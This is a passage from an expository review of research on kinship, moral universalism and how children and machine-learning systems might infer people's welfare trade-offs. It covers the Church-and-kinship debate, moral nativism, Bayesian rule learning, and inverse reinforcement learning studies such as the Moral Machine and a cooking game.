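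Beginning in late antiquity, the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, banned marriage between cousins and other relatives. In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019) proposed that these bans broke up Europe's clans and made people more individualistic, less loyal to their in-group and more trusting of strangers. They found that countries with longer exposure to the Church tended to score lower on an index of the strength of kin-based institutions.

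The global survey provides a more direct test of the link with kinship, because earlier studies had only indirect measures of how people weigh strangers against those close to them. These are the correlations between countries' average universalism and several other measures:

| Measure | Correlation with universalism | After controlling for income per person |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness of ancestral kinship | −0.18 | −0.42 |
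| Rate of cousin marriage today (log) | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ancestral reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Trust in the in-group minus trust in outsiders | −0.41 | −0.64 |

All the estimates have the sign the kinship theory predicts, but the raw correlation with ancestral kinship is too weak to rule out chance. It becomes clear only after controlling for income, and whether to do that depends on whether kinship affects income. If loose kinship helped to make the West rich, as Joseph Henrich argues in *The WEIRDest People in the World*, then income is partly a result of kinship, and controlling for it removes part of kinship's effect. On that account, the weaker raw correlation deserves serious consideration.

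These results also fit poorly with Henrich's picture of the rich West as unusually fair to strangers. Richer countries were slightly less universalist, entirely because of how people divided money within their own country (−0.43, compared with −0.01 for dividing it between compatriots and foreigners). This does not contradict his finding that people in communities more dependent on markets give more in games, because players in those games did not have to choose between a relative and a stranger.

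The strongest challenge to the part about the Church is Passmore and Watts's *WEIRD People and The Western Church*. Neighbouring nations and nations with a common origin tend to resemble each other, so 20 related countries are not 20 independent tests. When Passmore and Watts repeated the comparison without allowing for this, each century under the Western Church was associated with a fall of 0.23 standard deviations in the kinship index. When they used a family tree of languages to account for common ancestry, the fall shrank to 0.06, which was still distinguishable from zero.

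Passmore and Watts also question how Schulz and colleagues measured exposure to the Church. The measure counted a country's years under the Church only if its rulers had put the marriage rules into effect, and rulers may have been more willing to do that where clans were already weak. Third, Passmore and Watts doubt that European kinship was much like kinship elsewhere before the Church. Schulz says in the Harvard Gazette's *Roman Catholic Church ban in the Middle Ages loosened family ties* (2019) that there is good evidence it was. They reply that almost nobody recorded how ordinary people married, and that monogamy was probably common in Europe thousands of years before the Church. The Church's decrees could have followed a change already under way.

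A defender of the theory could fairly answer that using a language tree to control for ancestry also removes part of any effect the Church had, because peoples who speak related languages often came under the same Church. But if so, the data cannot separate the Church's effect from the effects of everything else those peoples inherited together. Passmore and Watts call their language tree coarse and want further tests. Ethiopia, the most universalist country in the survey, also fits poorly with a theory about the Western Church, because its ancient church was never part of the Western Church.

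The narrower claim that tight kinship and narrow concern go together does not depend on what medieval bishops did. Enke found this pattern among ethnic groups within countries and among migrants, as well as between countries. People who now live under the same laws and in the same economy still differed according to their ancestors' kinship, so present-day laws and economies cannot be the whole explanation. But migrants' home countries differ in more than kinship, and Cappelen and colleagues found that migrants from more democratic countries were also more universalist. Among people who had not migrated, spending a whole life under full democracy, rather than none of it, was associated with about 4 points more for the stranger, although this result was significant only after the researchers corrected answers they thought were reversed.

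Trust is also hard to interpret as evidence of these weights, because it is a belief about how others will behave, whereas a weight is how much one cares what happens to them. A woman who refuses to lend money to strangers may care about them as much as anyone does but expect them not to repay her. If the people around her do cheat outsiders, her distrust is accurate. A learner that saw only the refusal would underestimate her concern for strangers.

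### Professed duties beside behaviour

Several checks suggest that people's answers about imaginary money are related to how they behave. In earlier tests in the United States, answers to such questions correlated strongly with choices about real money, and universalists gave less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. Across the 60 countries, people who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to say they had helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave the stranger nothing. This difference is small, and the help was self-reported.

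In 11% of decisions, people gave the stranger more than the person close to them. Those who gave strangers the most in this way were less likely to report having helped one, so Cappelen and colleagues concluded that many of these answers were backwards because of confusion or an interviewer's mistake. They reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents. Because the question about helping guided this correction, it is not a fully independent check on the answers, although most results were very similar without the correction.

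*Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) mentions evidence from observed behaviour rather than self-reports. Diplomats in New York from countries with more cousin marriage were more likely to get parking tickets and less likely to pay them. The kinship theory would predict this, since unpaid tickets cost strangers in a foreign city money. But the pattern could also reflect what diplomats were used to getting away with at home, or what their ministries would reimburse.

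Behaviour alone, by contrast, doesn't show what people think is right. An official who hires his brother may think it his duty or may only fear his relatives, and counting such hires can't distinguish the two motives. The Afrobarometer answer "wrong but understandable" and the survey question about what is morally right can distinguish them if people answer honestly.

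## What moral diversity implies for learnability

Small children in different societies share in fairly similar ways, and then grow up to share as the adults around them do. If the weights they put on kin, group and strangers develop in the same way, then normal children acquire different weights in different places, and no single set of weights can be built into them. If the data they learn from would fit many other weights just as well, they must also bring something of their own that leads them to the local weights, though it is hard to say what.

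Both halves of this argument are weaker than they seem. The first half depends on the weights themselves differing between societies, but most of the evidence is about behaviour, which can differ for other reasons. An official in a country without unemployment pay may hire his brother because the brother would otherwise go hungry, even if he gives his brother no more weight than an American official gives his own. Children adopted abroad would be a better test, because they have the ancestry of one society and grow up among the adults of another.

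Even if the weights do differ, the argument rules out only weights that experience cannot change. Children might all start with the same default weights and move away from them. This seems to fit the younger children in five countries, who generally said that parents, friends and strangers all had to help. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the capacity and inclination to give other people's welfare some weight above zero are universal and need no learning.

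The second half of the argument establishes what a learner must have when the data arrive, but not how she got it. A six-year-old may rely on an assumption she learned at three, and that assumption need not be about morality. Nothing a child sees or hears directly shows how much weight to give kin, so Kleiman-Weiner concludes that something inside the mind must supply the missing information. He proposes the ability to model other people as agents with their own beliefs and desires, which a child also uses outside morality, for example to guess where her brother has hidden the biscuits.

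### Two societies that look alike from inside a family

Suppose people in society A have the weights from the earlier worked example: 0.3 on kin, 0.15 on the in-group and 0.05 on all people. People in society B put 0.1 on kin, 0.1 on the in-group and 0.3 on all people, with the same weights as A on self and reciprocity. A relative in the in-group has an α of 0.5 in both societies (0.3 + 0.15 + 0.05 in A and 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 in B), but a stranger from outside the group has an α of 0.05 in A and 0.3 in B.

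In both societies, a woman will give up 10 units of welfare if a relative gains more than about 13. For a stranger, the gain has to exceed 133 in A but only 22 in B. A girl who sees only family life cannot tell which society she lives in. Every choice she observes is equally probable in A and B, so by Bayes' rule even 10,000 observations would not change the probability she assigns to each.

The linguist Lisa Pearl (2021) describes the poverty of the stimulus as a situation in which several representations are compatible with the data but only one is correct. This description doesn't depend on the amount of data. The girl could settle her question by observing a single choice that involves a stranger. Suppose she sees a woman give up 10 so that a stranger can gain 30. Under the model's choice rule, this choice has a probability of over 99% in B and less than one in a million in A. Real people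 are less consistent, so she might need to see several such choices, but not thousands.

A learner who watched the neighbours as well as the family could tell society A from society B, but could not tell B from every alternative. One such alternative is society C, where people put a weight of 0.1 on kin, 0.35 on the in-group and 0.05 on all people, with the other weights unchanged.

| α of the person affected | Society A | Society B | Society C |
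|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in the in-group | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated in-group member | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Out-group stranger | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

A girl who never sees anyone deal with an outsider cannot tell B from C, however well she knows her village. If she still grows up with the right attitude to strangers, she got it from something other than the choices she saw.

### The analogy with language

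Noam Chomsky made the same kind of argument about grammar. As Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) recount in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, many people had thought children learn language through simple associations between stimulus and response. Chomsky replied that children acquire it without lessons and from poor examples, which they could do only if an innate faculty guided them. Hauser, Young and Cushman ask whether a universal moral grammar does the same for moral judgment.

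John Mikhail argues in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) that critics underestimate the complexity of what children learn. Parents could teach a list of simple commands, such as sharing toys and not hitting other children, but Mikhail thinks children learn something closer to a legal code. His examples elsewhere include a duty to rescue and the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine treats harm that someone intends as worse than harm they merely foresee, and few parents explain it to young children.

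A moral grammar identical in every detail for everyone could not explain why societies differ morally. Linguists had already faced this problem with language, since children learn Japanese as easily as English, and they had at least two solutions.

The first is called principles and parameters. Every child has the same principles, but some principles contain a switch that experience sets. Prinz (2007), in *Is Morality Innate?*, gives the example that some languages put prepositions before the noun, while others put their equivalents after it. Prinz, who opposes moral nativism, compares such traits to the sex of the blue-headed wrasse, a fish that lives in harems. When the male leader dies, the largest female becomes male. The environment selects one of only two settings. The philosopher Susan Dwyer (2006) proposes a universal moral grammar of this kind. The child's surroundings set the values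 of its principles, and each child ends up with a "moral idiolect", a personal version of the local morality.

Optimality Theory replaces the switches with a ranking. All languages share the same constraints but differ in which one takes priority when two conflict. Hawaiian ranks the constraint against consonant clusters above the one against adding sounds to a word, so "Christmas" became *Kalikimaka*. English allows the clusters. In a moral version, everyone would have the same principles, but each society would rank them differently.

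Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite both theories as possible models for moral learning, and their weighted principles resemble each in part. Everyone shares the same principles, and experience sets a value for each, as with parameters, but the values are continuous instead of binary. The weights also produce a ranking, but not a strict one. In Optimality Theory, one violation of a higher constraint outweighs any number of violations of lower ones. The woman from society A puts herself first, yet she would give up 10 units so that 134 strangers could gain one each. Under a strict ranking with herself at the top, no number of strangers would be enough. Harmonic grammar is the closest match in linguistics, because its constraints have weights and several minor violations can outweigh a major one.

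A theory that allows more possibilities requires more data. Six switches allow 2⁶ = 64 moral theories, and six principles can have 720 strict rankings. If the weights are positive, sum to one and come in steps of 0.05, there are 11,628 combinations. A learner who could ask perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions and always got true answers would need 6 questions for the switches, 10 for the ranking and 14 for the weights. The weights require fewer questions than one might expect, given that they represent how much people owe one another as well as the order of priority.

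The surveys suggest that a theory should represent how strongly societies favor closer people, as well as how they rank them. Family received the largest share in 55 of 60 countries, so a theory in which societies differed only in how they ranked family would treat nearly all of them alike. Yet the average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% to 46%. Discrete switches could produce this range only if countries contained different mixtures of people with different settings. That is possible, since half of all answers were exactly equal splits, but the switches would then describe individuals more than societies.

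Even if every society has some version of the six principles, they may not be innate. Prinz points out that most cultures have fire, clothing and marriage, and that these are unlikely to be innate. People everywhere have similar minds and face many of the same problems, so they often find the same solutions. Prinz suggests that people are naturally sociable, and that rules against harming others grow out of caring about one's companions. In the 2017 model, this would mean that attachments come first and internal alignment turns them into principles.

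Prinz also doubts that supposedly universal rules have much content. He thinks that a rule against harm "unless there is a good reason" is empty if a culture can count anything as a good reason, and that cultures have accepted a very wide range of reasons. Among the Ilongot of the Philippines, for example, a boy did not count as a man until he had taken the head of an innocent person from the next village. The same objection applies to a universal principle of kin, because any positive weight would satisfy it, even one too small ever to change a choice. A society's principle has content once its weight is definite, because the weight determines how large a competing benefit must be to override it, but that weight is the part children have to learn.

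### What adults tell children

Some opponents of nativism deny that the data are thin. Prinz told New Scientist (2012) that parents correct children between the ages of 2 and 10 about once every eight waking minutes. If a child is awake for 13 hours a day, that is nearly 100 corrections a day, or about 35,000 a year. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has similarly argued that adults organise children's learning environment, which gives children much more to learn from than what they happen to notice.

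Nativists answer that these corrections contain very little information. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites an analysis of conversations between parents and young children, which found that explicit instruction about moral rules was rare and usually consisted of something like "no!" or "don't!". This is compatible with the figure of 35,000 corrections, since many of them are presumably about spilled milk and bedtime. A girl who hears "no!" when she hits her sister also does not learn from it whom else she may not hit. If all the corrections concern relatives, they leave societies A and B as likely as they were before.

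Conversation can cover cases that never arise at home. A girl who asks what her mother would do if the person in trouble were a stranger may quickly learn something she could not have learned from years of watching her family. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that a learner might learn faster by asking about ambiguous cases in this way.

Slogans are less useful because they can be ambiguous. "Family comes first!" could mean that kin has the largest weight after self, which is true in A and false in B. It could also mean that relatives matter more than strangers, which is true in B too, where the weights are 0.5 and 0.3. So a mother in B could say it sincerely, and her daughter would have to work out which meaning she intended.

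### Inferring how far a rule reaches

The philosopher Shaun Nichols accepts that adults leave much unsaid, and argues that children fill the gaps by ordinary statistical reasoning. His book *Rational rules* (2021) applies this idea to several features of moral rules. According to *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023), Nichols thinks that children learn that a rule exists mostly by being told, and must then infer what it covers from the cases in which adults say someone has broken it.

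The main tool is the size principle. May explains it with a friend who picks one of several dice, with 6 to 10 sides, and rolls it 12 times without getting anything above 5. Any of the dice could have done this, but the six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely to have done it as the ten-sided one. In general, if the examples are random draws from the cases that a rule covers,

probability of the examples, given the rule = (1 / number of cases covered)ⁿ

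where n is the number of examples. Suppose a school has two classes of 12, and a new pupil sees a teacher tell off four children for wearing hats, all from the same class. The rule may bind only that class, which makes 12 possible offenders, or the whole school, which makes 24. The four examples fit both rules. But their probability is (1/12)⁴ under the narrow rule and (1/24)⁴ under the broad one, so they favour the narrow rule by 2⁴ = 16 to 1. If the pupil thought the two rules equally likely at first, the broad rule's probability falls to 1/17, or about 6%.

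Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, offered this as an alternative to an innate moral grammar. For example, a rule about litter might forbid only dropping it, or it might also forbid leaving other people's litter on the ground. If every violation a child hears about involves somebody dropping litter, the narrow rule is the better inference, and she can reach it without an inborn distinction between doing and allowing. The same reasoning applies to rules that bind or protect only some people. Partington and colleagues mention the Mbuti of central Africa, who reportedly thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers.

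The researchers tested the principle on 480 adults and 120 children aged 5 to 8. Participants saw an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About a third of each group wore ribbons. A video showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, with the statement "This is against the rule" about each. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The researchers varied how much of the island's population belonged to the group in the video, and compared participants' answers with those of a Bayesian model that had no initial bias toward narrow or broad rules.

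| Group's share of the island | Broad rule, unbiased learner | Broad rule, adults | Broad rule, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults extended the rule to the other group less often when the examples came from a small group, as the size principle predicts. Children aged 7 and 8 did the same, while those aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everybody regardless of the group's size. This is good evidence that people do not need a tribal instinct to learn a rule that binds only one group. At every age, participants extended the rule to the other group more often than the unbiased learner did.

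Partington and colleagues explain this with a prior that favours broad rules. Without some such preference, examples from one group would never lead a learner to a broad rule, because the size principle always favours the narrowest rule that fits. But no single prior accounts for the adults' answers. If the percentages are degrees of belief, the prior odds for the broad rule would have to be about 2 to 1 when the group made up 80% of the island, 10 to 1 at 50% and 240 to 1 at 20%. People probably also gave the examples less weight than the formula does.

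They may have been right to, because the formula assumes that the examples are a random sample of all violations, and a child at home doesn't see a random sample. Suppose a rule binds everybody, but outsiders commit only 13% of the violations she sees, roughly their share of the decisions in the 2017 simulation of inference. The chance that four violations in a row come from her own group is then 0.87⁴, or 57%. Four such examples favour the narrow rule by only 1.7 to 1, and she would need about 20 to reach 16 to 1. A child who applied the size principle without allowing for this would conclude that many general duties held only within her own group.

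A broad first guess carries a different risk, because it is harder to correct. One scolding of an outsider will correct a girl who wrongly thinks that a rule binds only her group, but no scolding will correct her if she wrongly thinks that it binds everybody, since every violation of the narrow rule also violates the broad one. Linguists call this the subset problem, and one proposed solution is that children begin with the narrowest grammar that fits. Yet the younger children on the island, like those whom Marshall and colleagues asked about helping, began with a broad duty. To narrow it, they must either notice that the scoldings they expect never come or see a more direct counterexample. Choices between people provide one when an adult turns a stranger away without being criticized.

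People sometimes need fewer examples than the size principle requires. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, discuss the finding that participants inferred from a single violation that a rule forbade doing something but not allowing it. If the narrow rule covered 12 cases and the broad rule 24, the size principle would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1 after one example. Ayars and Nichols propose that people have formed an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are generally like, although an innate bias could also explain the finding. Most rules that people learn are about acts, so they expect the next one to be too. In the same way, someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found each to be all one colour needs only one marble from the eleventh to infer the colour of the rest.

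An overhypothesis about rules, meaning a belief about what rules are generally like, plays the same role as the group average in the 2017 model. It weakens the argument that knowledge must be innate because the data are sparse, since a learner can bring strong assumptions to a new case that she learned from earlier ones. But this learning needs a starting point, because a child must already be able to tell acts from omissions and one group from another before she can form an overhypothesis.

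### Differences in weights, categories and welfare

When two societies treat a cousin differently, they may differ in how much weight they give to kin, in whether they count a cousin as kin, or in what they think would be good for the cousin. The learner faces a different problem in each case.

To learn how much weight each relationship carries, the learner needs to see choices that trade off one relationship against another, and she needs to see people from every circle. The comparison of A, B and C shows what happens when a circle is missing.

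Categories are harder to learn. In many matrilineal societies, a child belongs to the mother's family, and the mother's brother has duties that elsewhere fall to the father. The simulated learner in the 2017 model was given such facts, but a child has to learn them. Suppose a woman in society A refuses to give up 10 so that a cousin in her in-group can gain 20. If society A counts cousins as kin, the cousin's α is 0.5 and she would almost never refuse. Otherwise, it is 0.2 and she would nearly always refuse. A learner who assumed that cousins are kin would conclude that she cares little about kin and expect her to neglect her brother too.

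There are also a great many possible categories. Twenty people can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that real people belong to several groups at once, some of which nobody can see. A learner therefore needs clues besides people's choices, such as kinship terms, dress, and who eats with whom. The researchers also note that once a learner knows what the members of a group tend to value, it can use a person's values as a clue to whether he belongs.

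What counts as welfare may be the hardest of the three to learn from choices. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse a blood transfusion for a child they love because they believe accepting it would deprive the child of something more important than life. An observer who counts only health would infer that they give the child very little weight. The formula multiplies the weight on a person by the benefit to that person, so different combinations of weight and benefit can produce the same choice. An aunt who values a unit of her nephew's welfare at 0.3 and thinks a favour is worth 14 to him acts the same as one who values it at 0.6 and thinks the favour is worth 7. To separate weight from benefit, a learner needs independent evidence of what people in the community consider good for someone, such as what they seek for themselves and what they congratulate one another on.

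A child has to use largely the same events to learn who belongs to each category, how actions affect people's welfare, and how much weight to give each person's welfare, so a mistake about categories or welfare will lead to a mistake about weights. Researchers can make the same mistake. Some of the apparent diversity in weights may be diversity in who counts as family or in what people think a gift is worth, so societies could have more similar weights than their behaviour suggests.

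### Too little structure and too much

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trade-off in how much structure to build into a learner. A learner with too little needs too much data and cannot deal with new people, while one with too much cannot represent the moral theories that some people hold.

Suppose a learner needs ten good observations to estimate one number. In a village of 100, a learner that estimates a separate value for each of a woman's 99 neighbours needs 990 observations of her, and still cannot predict how she would treat a newcomer. A learner that assumes she values everybody else equally needs only ten observations and can apply the result to anyone, but in society A it will always expect her to do too little for relatives and too much for strangers. A learner that estimates six weights needs about 60 observations and can represent societies A, B and C. The best choice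 depends partly on how much the learner will see. If it will only ever see ten observations, it may predict her behaviour better by assuming she values everyone equally than by estimating six weights poorly.

More data cannot correct an error caused by the structure a learner assumes. If people give their siblings a weight of 0.3 and their cousins 0.1, a learner that can only sort people into kin and others cannot learn their morality, because it must give siblings and cousins the same weight. With more data, it will grow more confident in a number that is wrong for both.

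A learner can avoid much of the trade-off if its built-in assumptions make some moral theories unlikely but none impossible. Suppose a child starts out 99% sure that people everywhere are like those in A, and each observation of how people around her treat strangers favours B by 3 to 1. After four observations the odds still slightly favour A, at 99 to 81, and after five they favour B, at 243 to 99. If she had given B a probability of zero, it would have stayed at zero whatever she observed, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. We can therefore infer little from the diversity of societies about how strongly children may lean towards some moralities at the start. But it does mean that children must be able to consider every morality they actually acquire. If Prinz's reading of the anthropology is right, these include some in which killing a stranger counts as an achievement.

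## Machines that learn trade-offs from observed choices

Researchers can control everything a machine observes in training and then inspect the weights it has learned, neither of which is possible with a child. Several teams have therefore used machines to test whether a learner can infer people's trade-offs from their behaviour, mostly with a method called inverse reinforcement learning.

### Working back from behaviour to rewards

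In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the program can get into. The program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This works well for a game with points, but less well for making a machine share as readily as the people around it, because nobody knows what number to put on sharing. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes what people do and looks for a reward function that would have led them to do it.

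*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this method that starts with a guess at the rewards. The program works out how it would act under that guess, and compares how often it would end up in each situation with how often people did. It raises the reward for situations that people reached more often than it would, lowers the reward for those they reached less often, and repeats. Suppose people in a cooking game hand an onion to their partner on 20 of every 100 trips, but a program with the current rewards would do so on only 5. The next update raises the reward for handing over an onion, so the program shares more.

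If somebody moved the onions to the other side of the kitchen, a program that only copied people's movements would fail, but one that had learned what people were trying to achieve could work out a new route.

The learner in the 2017 model has an easier task than a program doing inverse reinforcement learning, because it observes separate decisions and is given the value of each option to everyone affected. In inverse reinforcement learning, the benefit of an act may come only several steps later, and the program usually has to infer both what people want and how they weigh it against what others want.

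### Choosing between strangers in the Moral Machine

An early application to real people kept the simpler format of separate decisions. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues adapted the 2017 model to answers from the Moral Machine, an online survey about a driverless car whose brakes had failed. Respondents chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, knowing which characters would die in each case. By October 2017, more than 3 million people in over 180 countries had given over 30 million answers. Each session had 13 scenarios, with characters drawn from a set of 20 who differed in age, sex, fitness, social status and species. The characters were either passengers or pedestrians, and some pedestrians were crossing on a red light.

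The researchers described the characters and their circumstances with 18 features, such as being old or being a doctor, and gave each respondent a weight for every feature. Suppose a respondent puts a weight of 1 on each person, adds 0.5 for a child and subtracts 0.4 for anyone crossing on red. If the car stays on course, it spares a child and two adults in the car, which is worth 3.5 to him. If it swerves, it spares three elderly pedestrians who are crossing on red, which is worth 3 − (3 × 0.4) = 1.8. The difference is 1.7, so the model gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹·⁷), or about 15%, that he tells the car to swerve.

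Like the 2017 learner, this one used hierarchical inference. It also estimated how much group members disagreed about each feature and which weights tended to be correlated, neither of which the earlier learner estimated. If people who put a high weight on infants also put a high weight on pregnant women, a person's answer about an infant is evidence about both weights.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the group-level estimates helped by training the model on eight answers from each respondent and predicting the other five. They compared it with three simpler models. One gave everybody the same weights on characters, another gave everybody the same weights on features, and the third estimated each respondent's weights without using the other respondents' answers. As the number of respondents rose from 4 to 128, the full model's predictions kept improving, while the third model's did not,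 because it still had only eight answers from each person. The paper shows the accuracies only in a graph, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. The researchers also treated all the respondents in each test as a single group, so the results support pooling data across people but do not show whether a learner gains by keeping a separate average for each society.

Among 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over scenarios in which the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%, even though the model had not learned from response times. This is what one would expect if people weigh the two options against each other and sometimes find them nearly equal.

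However, every character in the survey is a stranger to the respondent, who is not in the car. His answers can show whether he would spare a doctor before an old man, but they provide no information about the weights he gives to self, kin or reciprocity. Kim and colleagues kept the general design of the 2017 model, with its weighted features and group averages, but replaced its relationships with personal traits.

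A later model from the same year, presented in *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018), also draws on the Moral Machine. According to the paper, unlike the approach of Kim and colleagues, this model can represent preferences that vary with context and lets researchers constrain what it learns. Representing such preferences would help with the professor who favours relatives at home but not in her office.

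### Sharing onions in a cooking game

Oliveira and colleagues wanted a program to learn from what people did, as a child would, rather than from survey answers. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help others more, because earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist.

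Each participant ran one half of a kitchen and had 60 seconds to deliver as many onion soups as possible. Her partner in the other half was a computer program. Her onions were close to her stove, but the partner had to walk much further to get its own. She could save it the walk by putting an onion on a counter between them, although this took time she could have spent on her own soups. The partner called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

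In the first round, the White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and the Latino participants shared 0.24. The researchers divided the play into 2,958 short sequences, each lasting from when a participant picked up an onion until she put it down. In 476 sequences (16%), she gave the onion to her partner. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function for each group. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, a partner holding an onion was worth 0.08 in the function learned from White participants and 0.27 in the one learned from Latino participants.

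These numbers look like welfare trade-off ratios, but their order is more reliable than their size. The second number is over three times the first, although the Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as many onions. One possible reason is that the programs also learned a value for an onion lying on the counter, so they had to divide the credit for each act of sharing between two features. An onion in a partner's hand is also further from becoming soup than an onion in the pot, so the two don't represent equal amounts of welfare.

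The researchers next tried the learned rewards in six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. In all six, the program trained on Latino participants assigned a higher value to sharing, relative to cooking, than the other program did. The participants had played only in the original kitchen, so the results show that the difference between the reward functions carries over to new layouts, but not that people would have behaved as the programs predicted.

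The researchers also tried a task involving money instead of cooking. A program started with 5 units of money and another agent with 2. At each of 100 steps, both had to pay expenses of 1 or 2 units, and the program could either keep its money or give 1 unit away. Occasionally the program received a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other agent received 2. The researchers replaced the reward for "the other agent has an onion" with one for "the other agent has money" and kept its value at 0.08 or 0.27. Each program also received a reward of 1 for having money itself and a penalty of 1 for running out.

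The program with the higher reward gave more often, and both programs tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had nothing. Each program's salary averaged about 1.25 units a step and its expenses 1.2, so a gift could easily leave it without money before the next payday. It would then lose far more than the 0.08 or 0.27 it gained while the other agent had money. Giving therefore made sense only when a program had savings to spare, and the program that gained more from the other agent's money would accept a greater risk.

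The second task is therefore a weak test of transfer. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the features by hand. Deciding that an onion corresponds to money is the step a learner would find hardest, and once the researchers had done it, the program with the larger number was almost certain to give more. They also acknowledge that nobody has checked whether Latino and White participants would differ in the same way when giving money. They cite a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played an economic game differently when researchers presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A program that learned from one version of that game would mispredict the other, even though the people and the payoffs were the same.

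The difference between the two groups is uncertain. It was statistically significant only in the first round. Participants received $2 however many soups they delivered, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay. Women made up 78% of the White group but 52% of the Latino group, and men shared more than women in the first round. The difference between men and women was about twice as large as the one between the two groups. Oliveira and colleagues report that the Latino participants still shared significantly more after they controlled for gender, but they trained the programs on each group's play without adjusting for gender, so the "White" program may have partly learned how women play.

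Knowing someone's group would not help much in predicting how she plays either. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. In surveys and games across societies, a person's society explained a similarly small share of the variation between individuals. The programs in the cooking study learned one reward function per group and, unlike a hierarchical learner, could not adjust it to an individual.

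In the second round, participants played on the disadvantaged side of the kitchen, and a randomly chosen half of them received onions from their partner. In the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as they had in the first, while the others' sharing hardly changed. The reward functions could not represent this effect because the researchers had trained them on the first round and included no feature for past help. The 2017 model has principles of reciprocity for such cases.

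### Why the same acts fit many values

A program can reproduce people's behaviour perfectly and still misrepresent what they value. Suppose we add 5 to a cook's reward each time she picks up an onion and subtract 5 each time she puts one down. If she puts down every onion she picks up, the changes cancel out and she has no reason to act differently, but the new reward function suggests that she loves holding onions. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that ambiguity of this kind remains when a learner observes a single group of people, even if each person's level of altruism is already known.

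The problem gets worse if people make mistakes. A cook who never shares may not care about her partner, or she may have failed to notice his call for help. More data may not help, since she might miss every call. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that choosing the simplest explanation that fits people's behavior is not enough on its own to separate their values from their errors.

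The official who hires his brother illustrates the difficulty. The obvious explanation is that he wants his brother to do well and chooses sensibly. He could also want his brother to do badly but always pick the option that serves his aims worst. The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts exactly the same choices and is hardly more complicated, since it only reverses what he wants and how he chooses.

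The choice rule in the 2017 model has the same symmetry. The probability of each choice depends on β multiplied by expected utility, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. The simulated learner avoided this ambiguity because its designers had fixed β at 5 and made all the weights positive, neither of which it could have learned from the observed choices.

A learner therefore needs some assumptions about how people's choices can fail to reflect what they want. Kim and colleagues suggest that response times could help identify ordinary mistakes. If somebody hesitates for a long time and then makes a choice that does not fit her others, she may have made a mistake. But response times would not rule out the perverse official, because he would also hesitate when two options were nearly equal. People reject the idea that he is perverse because they already believe that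 others mostly try to get what they want, and a machine would have to start with the same assumption.

### Separating altruism from private reward

Villin and Dimitrakakis deal with a narrower ambiguity that matters directly for welfare trade-offs. Someone who helps a colleague may care about the colleague or may just enjoy the work. In their model, each person has a private reward and a level of altruism, λ, which is how much she values other people's rewards relative to her own:

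total reward = private reward + λ × average private reward of the others

The parameter λ is the weight a person gives to other people's average reward relative to her own. At λ = 0 she ignores the others, at 1 she values their average reward as much as her own, and at −1 she wants them to do badly as much as she wants to do well herself. The proposed approach is to observe the same person with different companions.

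Suppose Anna often tidies the kitchen when she works with Ben, who gains 10 from it, and her behaviour implies that tidying is worth 5 to her in total. She might enjoy tidying for its own sake and not care about Ben, or she might get no pleasure from it and have a λ of 0.5. When she works with Cara, who gains only 2, Anna tidies less, as if it were now worth only 1. This rules out the first explanation, because if she were tidying for pleasure, it would still be worth 5. If *a* is her private reward, then

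a + 10λ = 5 and a + 2λ = 1

so 8λ = 4, which gives λ = 0.5 and *a* = 0.

The actual problem is harder because the learner is not given Ben's and Cara's gains, and must infer everyone's private rewards and altruism together. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that this is possible if each person appears in two groups whose other members behave differently enough to change what her own actions lead to. The learner can then recover everyone's level of altruism exactly, and their private rewards up to a constant. In two-player games, three people taking turns to play in pairs can be enough.

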